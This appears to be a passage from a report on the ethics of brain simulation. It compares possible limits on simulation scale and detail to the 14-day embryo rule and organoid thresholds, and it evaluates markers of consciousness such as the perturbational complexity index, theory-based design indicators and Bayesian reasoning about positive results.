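A stopping stage is the point in scale, detail or completeness beyond which a limit forbids simulation. A review board can judge proposals one at a time, but a laboratory planning years of work also needs to know roughly where the board will refuse, and it can plan around a stopping stage. Biology has some precedents. Britain has restricted research on human embryos by age since 1990, and two bioethicists have proposed a developmental threshold for lab-grown brain tissue. In both cases, people had to choose a number before the underlying moral question was settled.

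### The 14-day rule for embryos

In 1984 the Warnock Committee, which advised the British government on fertility treatment, recommended that scientists not keep human embryos for research beyond 14 days. Bristows' *Human embryo research* notes that this was not long after the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. According to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the British regulator, research must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells that marks where the body's long axis will run. Until about then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people think there isn't yet a definite individual to protect.

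The biology supported a limit somewhere within a span of a few days, not specifically at day 14. Mary Warnock, who chaired the committee, wanted a limit that an inspector could check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." She also denied that the committee had chosen the number arbitrarily.

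For decades the 14-day rule barely restricted scientists, because they couldn't keep embryos alive for that long. Now they increasingly can, and more of them want the limit moved. The Health Council of the Netherlands has recommended 28 days. Peter Thompson, chief executive of the HFEA, announced at a 2024 conference that the regulator also wanted an extension (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The International Society for Stem Cell Research has relaxed its support for the rule, according to the Progress Educational Trust (PET).

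Supporters of a longer limit hope to learn about miscarriage and congenital disorders from a period that researchers have hardly been able to observe. Briefly's *Human embryo research* points to the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, as a clear, visible cut-off for the new limit. Some opponents reject all embryo research, while others, as the HFEA acknowledged, want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before anyone extends the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has been reviewing the rule to inform the government's decision, and its *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research* promised a final report for mid-2026.

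A limit on brain simulation would probably have a similar history. Few researchers object to a limit they can't reach, but many will ask to move it once they could do useful work beyond it. BioEdge reports that one proposal for a 28-day limit promised "an inflexible barrier", but the same promise would have sounded just as convincing for the 14-day limit. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun, quoted in the same article, sees the rule as a tool of public policy and not as a strict line between right and wrong. If he is right, moving the limit isn't wrong, provided that the people who want to move it aren't the only ones deciding.

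The rule also has a gap, because it counts days of an embryo's development and some laboratories now build embryo-like structures from stem cells without fertilisation. Nova's *Китайски учени създадоха изкуствен човешки ембрион, способен да развива органи* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, describes a Chinese team's model that went through changes a natural embryo undergoes between days 14 and 21. It formed a neural tube, a primitive gut and a heart chamber that beat on its own. Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed an ethical framework for research on such models, and Starr (2026), in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*, asks which of their features matter morally.

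Careless wording could leave the same gap in a limit on brain simulation. A ban on "copying an animal's connectome" would not cover Blue Brain's rat cortex or the human-scale simulations described earlier, because their builders estimated the wiring instead of copying it.

### Eight possible stopping stages

A regulator could set the limit in at least eight places. Each is based on something that might matter, but a determined or careless team could get past any of them.

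| Stopping stage | What it tracks | Main argument for it | How a project could pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | Size | Anyone with the code can count them | Let one unit stand for ten neurons |
| Species | Evidence that the living animal feels | Animal-research law already works this way | Build a "generic" cortex that belongs to no species |
| Single regions only | Whether brain regions exchange signals | Several leading theories require them to | Connect two permitted regions |
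| Coupled regions only | Whether the model has any neurons | It spares clinical models of epilepsy | Replace one region's equations with a network of neurons |
| Biophysical detail | How much of a neuron's inner working the model reproduces | Cruder neurons resemble a brain less | Train a simple unit to copy a detailed one |
| Body and senses | Whether the model interacts with surroundings | Some theories make a body necessary | Publish the brain and let someone else attach a body |
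| Learning | Whether activity leaves lasting changes | Many useful models do without it | Train the network first, then load the finished connections |
| Length of run | How much experience there could be | Computers can log it automatically | Save the state and call the next run a new one |

A limit based on species is the best supported by evidence, because scientists can watch living mice and flies for signs of pain. But it doesn't depend on how much of the brain is simulated, so a ban on simulating mammals would forbid a model of a hundred rat neurons while allowing one of an entire octopus brain.

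Limits on detail usually assume that point neurons are safer than neurons with branches and ion channels. Collins (2018) gives this some support in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, arguing that point neurons are almost certainly too simple to reproduce an insect's behaviour realistically. He also describes how researchers fitted simple mathematical units to a very detailed model of a neuron's branches and produced highly similar activity. A rule that banned only listed components, such as ion channels, would allow this simpler version.

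Regulators might try to limit how detailed a simulation is by limiting its computing power. Collins estimates that simulating a fly brain takes about a billion operations a second with simple neurons and about 1.2 million billion with detailed ones. The second estimate looks too high. He multiplies the operations needed for one neuron with ion channels, 1.2 million a second, by the number of signals reaching synapses each second, when he should apparently multiply them by the number of neurons. Multiplying by 135,000 neurons gives about 160 billion operations a second. Even with a hundred branch segments per neuron, the total is only 16,000 billion, so a threshold set at Collins's figure would be about 75 times too high to restrict the detailed model. A team could also stay under a per-second limit by running the simulation more slowly, so the limit would have to cover the total operations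 for the whole run.

The case for forbidding a body comes from the enactive theory of consciousness. *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* (Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2022) describes this theory as holding that experience requires a body through which a creature can skilfully deal with its surroundings. According to this theory, a brain model without a body feels nothing, however complete it is.

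Other theories don't require a body, and people have vivid experiences in dreams while hardly moving or sensing anything. If those theories are right, forbidding a body could do harm. Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, suggest that brain tissue in a dish might suffer from sensory deprivation, and a simulated brain with no senses might too. Bodies are also easy to add. Collins describes a simulated worm that moved like a worm even though its muscles were springs and its body was a wireframe.

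Learning is weak evidence of experience, since people with profound amnesia can't form lasting memories but still feel pain. It may matter more for particular kinds of suffering, because a simulated mouse that can't learn can't come to dread the next trial. Learning also makes the other limits harder to apply, because the model changes while it runs and may acquire abilities that nobody reviewed. After researchers trained one model of a fly's visual system to track objects in videos, it became sensitive to the direction of movement, which nobody had programmed it to detect.

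A time limit works for embryos because an embryo's age is a good guide to its complexity. A simulated brain has all its neurons and connections from the first step, so if it can feel pain, it may do so within a second. Limiting the length of a run therefore limits only the amount of suffering. The rule should also count simulated time, because when a model runs 100 times slower than real time, an hour of computing covers only 36 seconds of brain activity.

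### Stopping at the level of regions

A single-region model simulates the neurons of one region, while a coupled-region model simulates the signals between regions without simulating individual neurons. A regulator could allow both kinds and forbid any model that connects regions neuron by neuron. This seems the most defensible meaning of stopping "at region level". The simulated mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, which has 86 connected regions, has already passed that limit.

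Several leading theories of consciousness support stopping at the simulation of a single brain region, because they imply that one region is unlikely to be conscious even when the model has millions of detailed neurons. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to broadcasting information across the brain, which an isolated piece of visual cortex cannot do. Higher-order theories require one part of the mind to monitor another, and recurrent processing theory requires feedback, usually between areas of the cortex.

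The limit would also do fairly little harm to medical research, since it would still allow the coupled-region models used for epilepsy and studies of how a drug affects a single circuit. It would prevent some projects, including any that needed to simulate, neuron by neuron, how a seizure spreads from one region to another.

This limit's weakness is that theories disagree about which brain regions are enough for consciousness. Supporters of global workspace theory emphasise a network that includes the front of the cortex, while supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) focus mainly on the back. Mark Solms places the source of feeling in the brainstem, partly because children born with almost no cortex show pleasure and distress. If he is right, a brainstem model could be sentient on its own, and the limit would permit it because it contains only one region.

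"Region" is also imprecise. The visual cortex is one region on a coarse map, but it contains many areas that send feedback to one another, which may be enough for consciousness according to recurrent processing theory. A usable rule would have to specify a brain atlas and which of its divisions count as regions.

Niikawa and colleagues offer a way to rank brain regions when nobody knows whether any of them is conscious. As a precaution, they assume that a piece of brain tissue is conscious, then ask what it might experience, given what the same part does in a person. Isolated visual cortex might experience a flash of light followed by darkness. Tissue resembling the limbic system, which is important for emotion, might have primitive emotions. The researchers call these inferences highly speculative and entirely dependent on the precautionary assumption. A board could still use them to decide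 which simulations to examine most closely. A small limbic or brainstem model would deserve more scrutiny than a much larger model of visual cortex, because it is more likely to have bad experiences.

Coupled-region models are less likely to be conscious on most theories, because they reduce each region to one number for its average activity and leave out nearly everything neurons do. A functionalist who believed that only the broad pattern of signals between regions mattered couldn't rule out consciousness in these models, but also couldn't rule it out in many ordinary control systems with a similar pattern.

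### Joining permitted parts

Two laboratories could each build a permitted region and then connect the two regions. Software for this already exists. Collins describes Neurokernel, a platform that lets research groups build separate parts of the fly brain and combine them, with the aim of eventually emulating the whole brain. Other software can replace one region in a model of coupled regions with a network of individual neurons. The laboratories might not intend to break the rule, and a third might connect the regions using downloaded files.

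Biologists already do something similar with living tissue. *‘Consciousnessoids’* (Lavazza, 2021) describes assembloids, which scientists make by separately growing brain organoids that resemble different regions and then placing them together. In one experiment, researchers joined organoids resembling human cortex to others resembling the striatum, a deeper structure involved in movement and motivation. The cortical neurons grew into the striatal tissue and formed synapses there. When the researchers stimulated the cortical neurons with light, the striatal neurons responded.

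The same group built a chain of three parts: cortex, hindbrain and spinal cord, and human muscle. The tissue formed its own connections, and the cortical neurons made the muscle contract by way of the spinal tissue. Lavazza proposes assembling separately grown regions to study how consciousness arises, and calls the result "consciousnessoids". He also thinks some of this research could need strict regulation.

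The striatal neurons matured electrically after the parts were joined, so a committee that had approved each part beforehand would have reviewed less mature tissue than the experiment produced. Joining simulated regions could also have unexpected results, because two networks that are quiet on their own may produce new, self-sustaining activity once they start to excite each other.

Joining simulations is harder than joining living tissue in one respect, because modellers have to specify the connections that tissue grows by itself. It is easier in others, because they can do it remotely, undo it and try a thousand different wirings in a week. A region-level limit therefore has to apply to connections as well as models. Anyone who wants to connect two permitted models should need the same approval as someone proposing to build the combined model from scratch. This rule would bind laboratories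 that depend on a funder or a journal, but not someone working alone with public files.

### A margin below the smallest sentient brain

A cautious regulator could instead take the smallest brain that might be sentient and set the limit well below it. With a margin of ten, the rule is

maximum neurons = neurons in the smallest possibly sentient brain ÷ 10

If flies might be sentient, the limit is 140,000 ÷ 10 = 14,000 neurons. If only mammals might be sentient, and the mouse stands in for the smallest mammal, the limit is 70 million ÷ 10 = 7 million neurons. Some shrews have fewer neurons than mice, so using a shrew instead would lower the limit somewhat. The table applies both limits to some existing simulations.

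| Simulation | Neurons | Limit of 14,000 | Limit of 7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain as 80 coupled regions | None | Allowed | Allowed |
| Worm with a body | 136 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Zebrafish eye-movement circuit | 3,000 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fruit-fly brain | About 127,000 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Blue Brain's piece of rat cortex | 4.2 million | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 to 10 million | Forbidden | Forbidden |
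| Human cerebellum on the K computer | 68 billion | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The choice of species changes the limit 500-fold, while the margin changes it only tenfold. The decision therefore depends mostly on whether to count flies as conscious, and no test can settle that. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that nobody knows which beings are conscious or how to test for consciousness.

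Brain size doesn't follow people's usual ranking of animals either. A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, fewer than a fly, but it is a vertebrate, and many people would more readily believe that it has feelings. A regulator who excluded insects but included young fish would end up with a limit of 10,000 neurons, lower than the limit for flies.

The limit also depends on which neurons the regulator counts. About 42 million of a mouse's 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, and people born without a cerebellum are conscious. If the regulator excludes those neurons, the mouse's count falls to 28 million and the limit to 2.8 million. The lower limit forbids Blue Brain's rat cortex, even though the assumptions about mice and the margin are unchanged. The simulated human cerebellum far exceeds both limits, but it is probably among the least worrying models in the table.

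Small models can be more worrying than their size suggests. The biophysicist Rodney Cotterill designed CyberChild, a simulated infant, as a test bed for studying consciousness. Each of its brain regions had only 21 neurons, but together the regions formed a fairly complex network. CyberChild would easily fall within either limit, as would a simulated fly brain with 14,000 units, each standing for ten neurons.

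Neuron count is still worth using because it is easy to check and identifies the largest projects, but it needs to be combined with other criteria. The embryo rule names a number of days and a visible change, and research stops at whichever comes first. A limit on brain simulation could similarly require a review at 14,000 neurons, or when a team connects regions neuron by neuron, adds a body or turns on long-term learning. A team that shrank its simulated fly to 14,000 units would still have to stop before connecting its regions or giving it a body. However, this rule would also cover the 136-neuron worm, which few people worry about, and an exemption for very small models might again exempt CyberChild.

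### Koplin and Savulescu's threshold at 20 weeks

Koplin and Savulescu based their proposed threshold for brain organoids on human development. By some estimates, consciousness begins at about 25 weeks of gestation and pain at about 30. Because the evidence is uncertain, Koplin and Savulescu couldn't rule out sentience at 20 weeks, so they treat an organoid as possibly conscious once it resembles the brain of a 20-week fetus. That threshold is only a fifth below the earlier estimate, a much narrower margin than a factor of ten.

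A 20-week fetus already has billions of neurons, far more than a mouse. But the fibres that carry signals from the senses mostly don't connect with its cortex until later. So anyone who thinks mice are conscious and 20-week fetuses aren't must care more about connections than about the number of neurons.

Koplin and Savulescu's proposal allows research to continue after 20 weeks. It has three tiers, each with its own rules. The last column of the table is only an illustration of how a regulator might adapt the tiers to simulations.

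| Tier | Brain organoids it covers | Rules | Possible counterpart in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not plausibly conscious | Equivalent to less than 20 weeks | Existing rules for stem cells and human tissue | A single region, or coupled regions without neurons |
| Possibly conscious | Equivalent to 20 weeks or more | Benefits must justify harms; use as few organoids as possible, with no more capacity to suffer than the research needs | Several regions connected neuron by neuron |
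| Possibly capable of advanced thought | Mature and able to interact with their surroundings | Also screen for mental abilities and meet the needs that come with them | The same, with a body and learning |

Koplin and Savulescu would even allow severe, long-lasting suffering if a critically important goal required it. They argue that absolute prohibitions on harm protect persons, and that societies already allow experiments on conscious animals. They consider conscious organoids unlikely to be persons, partly because organoids would have little meaningful contact with the world. This reasoning applies reasonably well to a simulated mouse, but not to an emulation of an adult human brain, which would have its donor's memories and mental abilities. For human emulation, the tiers would therefore need a point at which research stops.

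It is also hard to decide what counts as resembling a 20-week brain. Lavazza reports that after two and a half months the gene activity of some cortical organoids resembled that of a fetal brain at 19 to 24 weeks after conception. At ten months, a computer model trained on recordings from premature babies could estimate the organoids' age from their electrical patterns. Yet organoids were only four or five millimetres across and had no proper blood supply, so some had arguably reached the threshold in gene activity while remaining far below it in size. Simulations are even harder to place, because the mouse cortex on Fugaku has adult proportions but no brainstem and so doesn't correspond to any stage of development.

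Niikawa and colleagues accept much of this framework but would remove its lowest tier. Some theories, including IIT, allow that even very immature tissue has a primitive form of consciousness, so they think calling such tissue non-conscious is unjustified. They would restrict research on organoids that can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, and rank those organoids by how sophisticated the experiences are. Researchers would have to use the lowest-ranked organoid that could answer their question. Niikawa and colleagues also see no sharp boundary between the upper two tiers.

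Niikawa and colleagues' approach probably reflects the uncertainty better, but it gives a laboratory less guidance. They admit that it is hard to identify which tissue can feel good or bad. They also allow people to set the precaution aside if it causes great harm to others and most theories deny that the tissue is conscious. The "most theories" test is hard to apply because the result depends on whether five versions of global workspace theory count as one theory or five. Koplin and Savulescu's 20-week threshold may be wrong, but an ethics committee can at least debate whether a particular organoid has reached it.

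### Avoiding disputable cases

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza start from disagreement in their Design Policy of the Excluded Middle, an idea they have defended since *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). Their *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) argues that people should avoid creating an AI if it is unclear whether it would deserve moral consideration similar to a human being's.

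They argue that the creators of a system that might be a person would have two bad options. If they treated it as a person, they might let five people die in a fire to save six robots that felt nothing. If they didn't, they might be enslaving or killing someone who deserved as much consideration as they do. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel considers compromises, such as animal-like rights or rights weighted by how likely the system is to be a person. A laboratory that follows the policy never has to choose among these options.

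Schwitzgebel and Garza think precaution suits AI partly because creating human-like AI is optional, and nothing too terrible is likely to happen if people refrain. This is less clear for brain simulation, since restricting it may deprive patients of treatments. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that their policy could be very restrictive, and offer it as a guideline with exceptions. Better theories of consciousness would leave fewer disputed cases and allow more projects to proceed.

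The policy rules out emulating a whole human brain on an ordinary computer, because well-informed people disagree about whether the result would be a person. Many functionalists would say it was, while supporters of IIT would regard it as an unconscious machine. In principle the policy would permit an emulation whose personhood was beyond dispute, but making the emulation more accurate wouldn't settle the matter, because IIT's supporters object to the hardware.

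The policy's implications for flies and mice are much less clear. The 2020 wording covers only beings that might deserve human-like consideration. Schwitzgebel and Garza say they are unsure whether to extend it to AI comparable to non-human vertebrates, because people are so unsure what they owe to real ones. Schwitzgebel's *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2023) more broadly advises against creating AI systems "of disputable moral status". A funder who adopted the 2020 version could support a complete simulated mouse, but under the 2023 version it would have to refuse the mouse, and probably a simulated fly as well, as long as enough informed people thought that either might feel something.

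## Choosing the signs that would trigger a halt

A stopping stage limits what a laboratory may build, but nobody can be sure the limit is low enough. A laboratory that stays within it therefore also needs to watch for signs of consciousness and stop if they appear. Such a sign, or marker, is a measurable feature that people take as evidence that a system is conscious. It could be something the simulation does, a pattern in its activity or a feature of its design.

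A marker is useful only if conscious simulations show it more often than unconscious ones. Such markers are hard to find for brain simulations, because the builders are trying to reproduce what brains do, including the features that doctors and biologists use to recognise consciousness.

### Behaviour

People usually judge whether an animal is in pain by watching its behavior, which isn't possible with a brain that has no body. The bioethicist Henry Greely made this point in *Human Brain Surrogates Research*, writing that "in a vat, no one can hear you scream," a line the blogger Neuroskeptic quotes in *The Ethics of "Human Brain Surrogates"*.

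Greely was writing about living tissue, but his point also applies to a simulated cortex without a body. If its builders report seeing no signs of distress, a review board should not count that as evidence either way.

Giving the simulation a body would produce behaviour to watch, but not necessarily behaviour that reveals anything about the brain. In 2026 Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington showed this by making a worm's nervous system walk a fly's body. *The digital sphinx* describes the method:

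1. They turned the worm's connectome into a network of 302 simulated neurons. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection.
2. They fed signals from 148 sensors in a simulated fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, mixing the signals at random. Information about a leg joint could therefore reach a neuron that detects chemicals in a real worm.
3. They connected the worm's motor neurons to a separate artificial neural network, which converted the neurons' activity into forces on the fly's six legs.
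4. They trained this artificial network by deep reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which the network earns rewards for good results. Here it earned them by matching the recorded leg movements of real flies. The worm's own connections stayed as they were.

The fly walked realistically, with its legs well coordinated. But a worm has no legs, and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total. All the learning took place in the added network, so Brunton's team concluded that they could learn nothing about either animal from the walking.

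The journal eLife published the study with three reviews. The reviewers thought the warning was important but wanted better evidence for it. One asked the team to test its claim that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's connectome, or to shuffle the connectome and try again. The other two pointed out that worms' wriggling and flies' walking are both rhythmic, so the worm's circuits may have contributed to the result. One of these two doubted that a worm's connectome could so easily be made to produce other behaviour, such as navigating by sight.

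The same reviewer asked how the team could have recognised a meaningless model if they hadn't built it to be meaningless. A review board would face this question with every simulated animal. Comparing the model with a random network would partly answer it. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley thinks researchers should check whether a random network could produce the same behaviour. If it could, the behaviour is evidence of good training but only weak evidence about the brain model.

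Suppose a simulated mouse pulls its paw away from a hot surface. If the laboratory trained it to imitate recordings of real mice, a version with scrambled connections would probably learn to do the same, so the board should ignore the behaviour. It would be more worrying if the mouse began to avoid the area near the surface without any training to do so, even when this meant going without food, and the scrambled version never did. This wouldn't prove that the mouse felt pain, but it would be a good reason to pause.

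### The perturbational complexity index

Doctors who want to measure the complexity of an unresponsive patient's brain activity can use the perturbational complexity index (PCI), one of the best-tested markers of consciousness. When researchers disturb one part of a conscious person's brain, the effect spreads widely and different areas respond in different ways. In dreamless sleep or under most anaesthetics, the response is simpler. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, measured the index as follows:

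1. **Disturb.** A magnetic coil against the patient's head sends a brief pulse into the cortex, and repeats it roughly every two seconds.
2. **Record.** Sixty electrodes on the scalp pick up the response, and software estimates where in the cortex it came from. A statistical test then produces a table of ones and zeros. A one means that the pulse had a reliable effect at that place and moment.
3. **Compress.** An algorithm counts how many distinct pieces it needs to describe the table.
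4. **Normalise.** A table with very few ones is easy to compress whatever the brain is doing, so the researchers correct for the share of ones.
5. **Compare.** They take the patient's highest value from any stimulation site and compare it with a cut-off of 0.31.

The compression step looks for repetition. The algorithm reads along a row of digits and starts a new piece whenever it has found a sequence that hasn't occurred before. It splits 0101010101010101 into three pieces (0, 1 and one long repetition) and the less regular 0001101001000101 into six (0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101).

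The index is then

PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H)

where c is the number of pieces, L is the number of entries in the table, and H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable each entry is. If a fraction p of the entries are ones, then H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For a table of 10,000 entries with 10% ones, H is about 0.469, and a random table would need about 353 pieces. A response that needed 150 pieces would have an index of 150 ÷ 353 = 0.42, above the cut-off. One that needed 80 pieces would score 0.23.

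*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013), the first study to use the index, reported values of 0.19 to 0.31 in clearly unconscious patients and 0.32 to 0.49 in minimally conscious ones, who show slight or inconsistent signs of awareness. Two patients who were fully aware but almost completely paralysed scored between 0.51 and 0.62. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) describes a later check of the index on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. According to Sinitsyn and colleagues, a cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious states perfectly.

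Sinitsyn and colleagues tested the same cut-off on 24 patients in Moscow. It identified 11 of the 12 who were minimally conscious, or 92%, close to the 94.7% in the earlier work. Four of the 11 patients who seemed completely unresponsive also scored above it. They may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong. Six months later, one of the four had begun to show signs of awareness, two hadn't improved, and doctors had no follow-up information on the other.

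Few other markers have this much support, but all of it comes from living brains. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports that the index also collapses when researchers anaesthetise rats, which is encouraging for applying it to simulated rodents. But a higher value isn't always a stronger sign of consciousness. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* explains that normal wakefulness produces intermediate values and that a value of one would mean the system was completely fragmented or random. A badly tuned simulation might therefore pass the cut-off because its activity was disorderly.

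### The index in simulated brains

*Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* points out that the equipment and statistics the index requires limit its use in hospitals. Modellers can measure it much more easily, because they can stimulate any region and read the response of every other region directly. Several groups have already computed versions of the index on models of coupled brain regions.

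Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023), in *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, simulated a human cortex as 68 regions connected according to a brain scan. They stimulated the right premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, for 50 milliseconds. They then varied how strongly the simulated cells tire after firing, an effect that increases in a living brain during deep sleep. When the effect was weak, the response spread widely and the index was high. The index dropped sharply when they raised the setting from 40 to 60 picoamperes.

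*A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (Sacha, Tesler and colleagues, 2025) used a similar model to simulate anaesthetics. The simulations made inhibitory signals last longer, as propofol does, or made excitatory signals fade sooner, as ketamine and xenon do. The index was lower in both cases than in simulated wakefulness.

In *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the connections among 84 regions and the amount of random noise. A stimulus had a large effect on complexity only when the connections were of intermediate strength. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* instead compared models of healthy people with models of patients.

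| Study | Regions | Simulations | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman and colleagues | 68 | 40 per setting | Sharp drop in the sleep-like state |
| Sacha and colleagues | 68 | 60 per condition | Higher in wakefulness than in sleep or under either kind of anaesthetic |
| Breyton and colleagues | 84 | Many combinations of connection strength and noise | Complexity up to five times the unstimulated level |
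| *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics* | 90 | One per region for each person | Average of 130 for healthy people, 122 for minimally conscious patients and 116 for unresponsive ones |

These numbers aren't on the same scale. Breyton and colleagues divide the complexity after a stimulus by the complexity without one, so a stimulus that changes nothing scores 1. The last study uses another formula, which gives values above 100. A rule to stop at 0.31 would stop nearly every run under either formula. To use the clinical cut-off properly, a laboratory would have to simulate what electrodes on a scalp would record. Sacha and colleagues say that models need to reconstruct such signals more accurately before they can be compared closely with experiments.

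Some of the differences are also too small to classify a single run, so a halt rule based on one reading would often be wrong. In the patient models, values varied so much that a run from a healthy person's model would have a higher value than one from an unresponsive patient's model only about two times in three, assuming both sets of values follow bell curves.

Another problem is that a simulated drug may not put a model into the same state as the real drug puts a person. People under ketamine often dream, and the index stayed above 0.31 in the volunteers whose data Breyton and colleagues analysed. But the settings that Sacha and colleagues used for ketamine gave a low index, which would have been right for xenon, a drug that does make people unconscious. A laboratory therefore has to measure the state of the model itself.

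### Why a copy would show the marker anyway

The model that Goldman and colleagues built has no individual neurons and runs on an ordinary workstation. Hardly anyone would believe that changing one number in it from 60 to 40 could make it conscious, but that would follow if a high index proved that a system was conscious. The model responds like a waking brain because its equations and connections reproduce some of what a waking brain does, and it would respond that way whether or not it felt anything.

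Neuroscientists have found neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies experience, and modellers can reproduce this activity. In *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness*, Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers (2018) argue that simulating these correlates isn't the same as simulating consciousness. A correlation doesn't explain why the activity and the experience occur together, and even people who think the mind is separate from the brain can accept that they do.

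A marker of consciousness can't settle whether a simulated brain has experiences. Functionalists would expect a detailed enough simulation to have them, and their opponents disagree, but both sides expect an accurate simulation to show the marker. The marker can only indicate which state the simulation would be in if simulations can be conscious.

*Segregated brain state during hypnosis* notes that researchers often justify the index by appealing to integrated information theory (IIT). But supporters of IIT would dismiss a high index in a model running on a conventional computer. To test a simulation by IIT, they would have to disturb the computer's circuits rather than the simulated brain regions.

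The index could still make research safer. If an experiment doesn't require waking activity, the laboratory could keep the model in a sleep-like state and check that its index stayed low. This would usually be a small burden, and if functionalism is true, it would reduce the risk. It wouldn't eliminate it, because a low index may not mean the same thing in a model as in a person.

### Indicators in the design

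Behaviour and brain-like activity appear only when a simulation is running, and by then it may already be conscious. Reviewers can, however, inspect a simulation's design before it runs.

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers, published a list of 14 design indicators in 2023, and the latest version of their method appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025. They took the indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. The list includes:

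- feedback loops in the parts of a system that process its senses;
- a workspace of limited capacity that makes its contents available to all the specialised parts;
- a way of telling reliable perceptions from noise;
- a model of what the system is paying attention to;
- flexible pursuit of competing goals;
- a model of how the system's own actions change what it senses.

A system with more of the indicators is a stronger candidate for consciousness, and how much stronger depends on how plausible one finds the theories behind them. The method sets no threshold that a system must reach to count as conscious. It also takes computational functionalism as a working assumption, so a supporter of integrated information theory (IIT) would have little reason to worry about a system with many of the indicators.

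Butlin and colleagues designed the list for AI systems, which engineers usually build without copying a brain. A complete simulated mouse would have whichever of these features real mice have, so reviewers would learn much less from checking it against the list. The list is more useful for partial models. An isolated piece of visual cortex has feedback loops but no workspace. If its builders proposed connecting it to the front of the cortex, reviewers could see that the change would add a workspace. The rule could require a new review whenever a design change would add an indicator.

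Leaving out individual neurons may not be enough to avoid the indicators. Farisco and colleagues describe the neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz's view that conscious perception depends on networks of neuron groups and can't be explained at the level of single cells. If he is right, a model that represented each group by a few numbers might keep the important structure. The 68-region models are probably too coarse for this, but coupled-region models with many thousands of units are already possible.

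In 2019 Pennartz, Farisco and Kathinka Evers, who all worked in the Human Brain Project, proposed six indicators of their own, mainly for animals:

- goal-directed behaviour and learning from an internal model of the world;
- brain structures that can combine information from several senses;
- the ability to judge how reliable one's own perceptions are;
- memory for particular events;
- susceptibility to illusions;
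- certain kinds of behaviour in space.

They would combine the scores into an overall grade, much as doctors do when they assess a patient in a coma, and would not treat any single score as decisive.

Five of the six depend mainly on what an animal does, so someone assessing a simulated cortex without a body could score only its brain structures. Entering zeros for everything else would give the simulation a low total just because it has no body. The assessor should leave those entries blank and judge the simulation on what can be observed. Even brain structures should be scored with care, since a marker that works in one kind of system may fail in another. Discover Magazine reports the same worry about organoids, whose neural correlates of consciousness might differ from those of people.

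### What a positive result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a marker should change someone's estimate:

chance after a positive result = (P × S) / (P × S + (1 − P) × F)

P is the chance, before the test, that the simulation is conscious. S is the marker's sensitivity, the share of conscious simulations that show it. F is the false-positive rate, the share of unconscious simulations that also show it. The values in the following examples are invented.

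Suppose a simulation has a 5% chance of being conscious, and the marker appears in 90% of conscious simulations and 50% of unconscious ones. Out of 1,000 such simulations, 50 would be conscious, and 45 of those would show the marker. Of the 950 unconscious ones, 475 would show it too. So of the 520 simulations that tested positive, only 45 (8.7%) would be conscious. Of the 480 that tested negative, 5 (1.0%) would be conscious.

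A false-positive rate of 50% may sound too high for a marker that works so well in hospitals. But a hospital patient is a living person, and everyone agrees that living people can be conscious. With simulations, that is part of what people disagree about. Suppose a board member thinks there is a 10% chance that simulations can be conscious at all, and a 50% chance that this one is in a conscious state if they can. Together these also give 5%. Now imagine a marker that never makes a mistake about whether activity is like that of a waking brain:

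| Out of 1,000 cases | Number | Test positive |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations can be conscious, and this one is | 50 | 50 |
| Simulations can be conscious, but this one is in a sleep-like state | 50 | 0 |
| Simulations can't be conscious | 900 | 450 |

Half of the last group have waking activity, so they test positive even though they feel nothing. The false-positive rate is therefore 450 out of 950, or 47%. After a positive result, the chance that the simulation is conscious is 50 out of 500, or 10%. Better equipment can't raise this further, because 10% was the board member's estimate of the chance that simulations can be conscious at all, and the marker provides no evidence about that.

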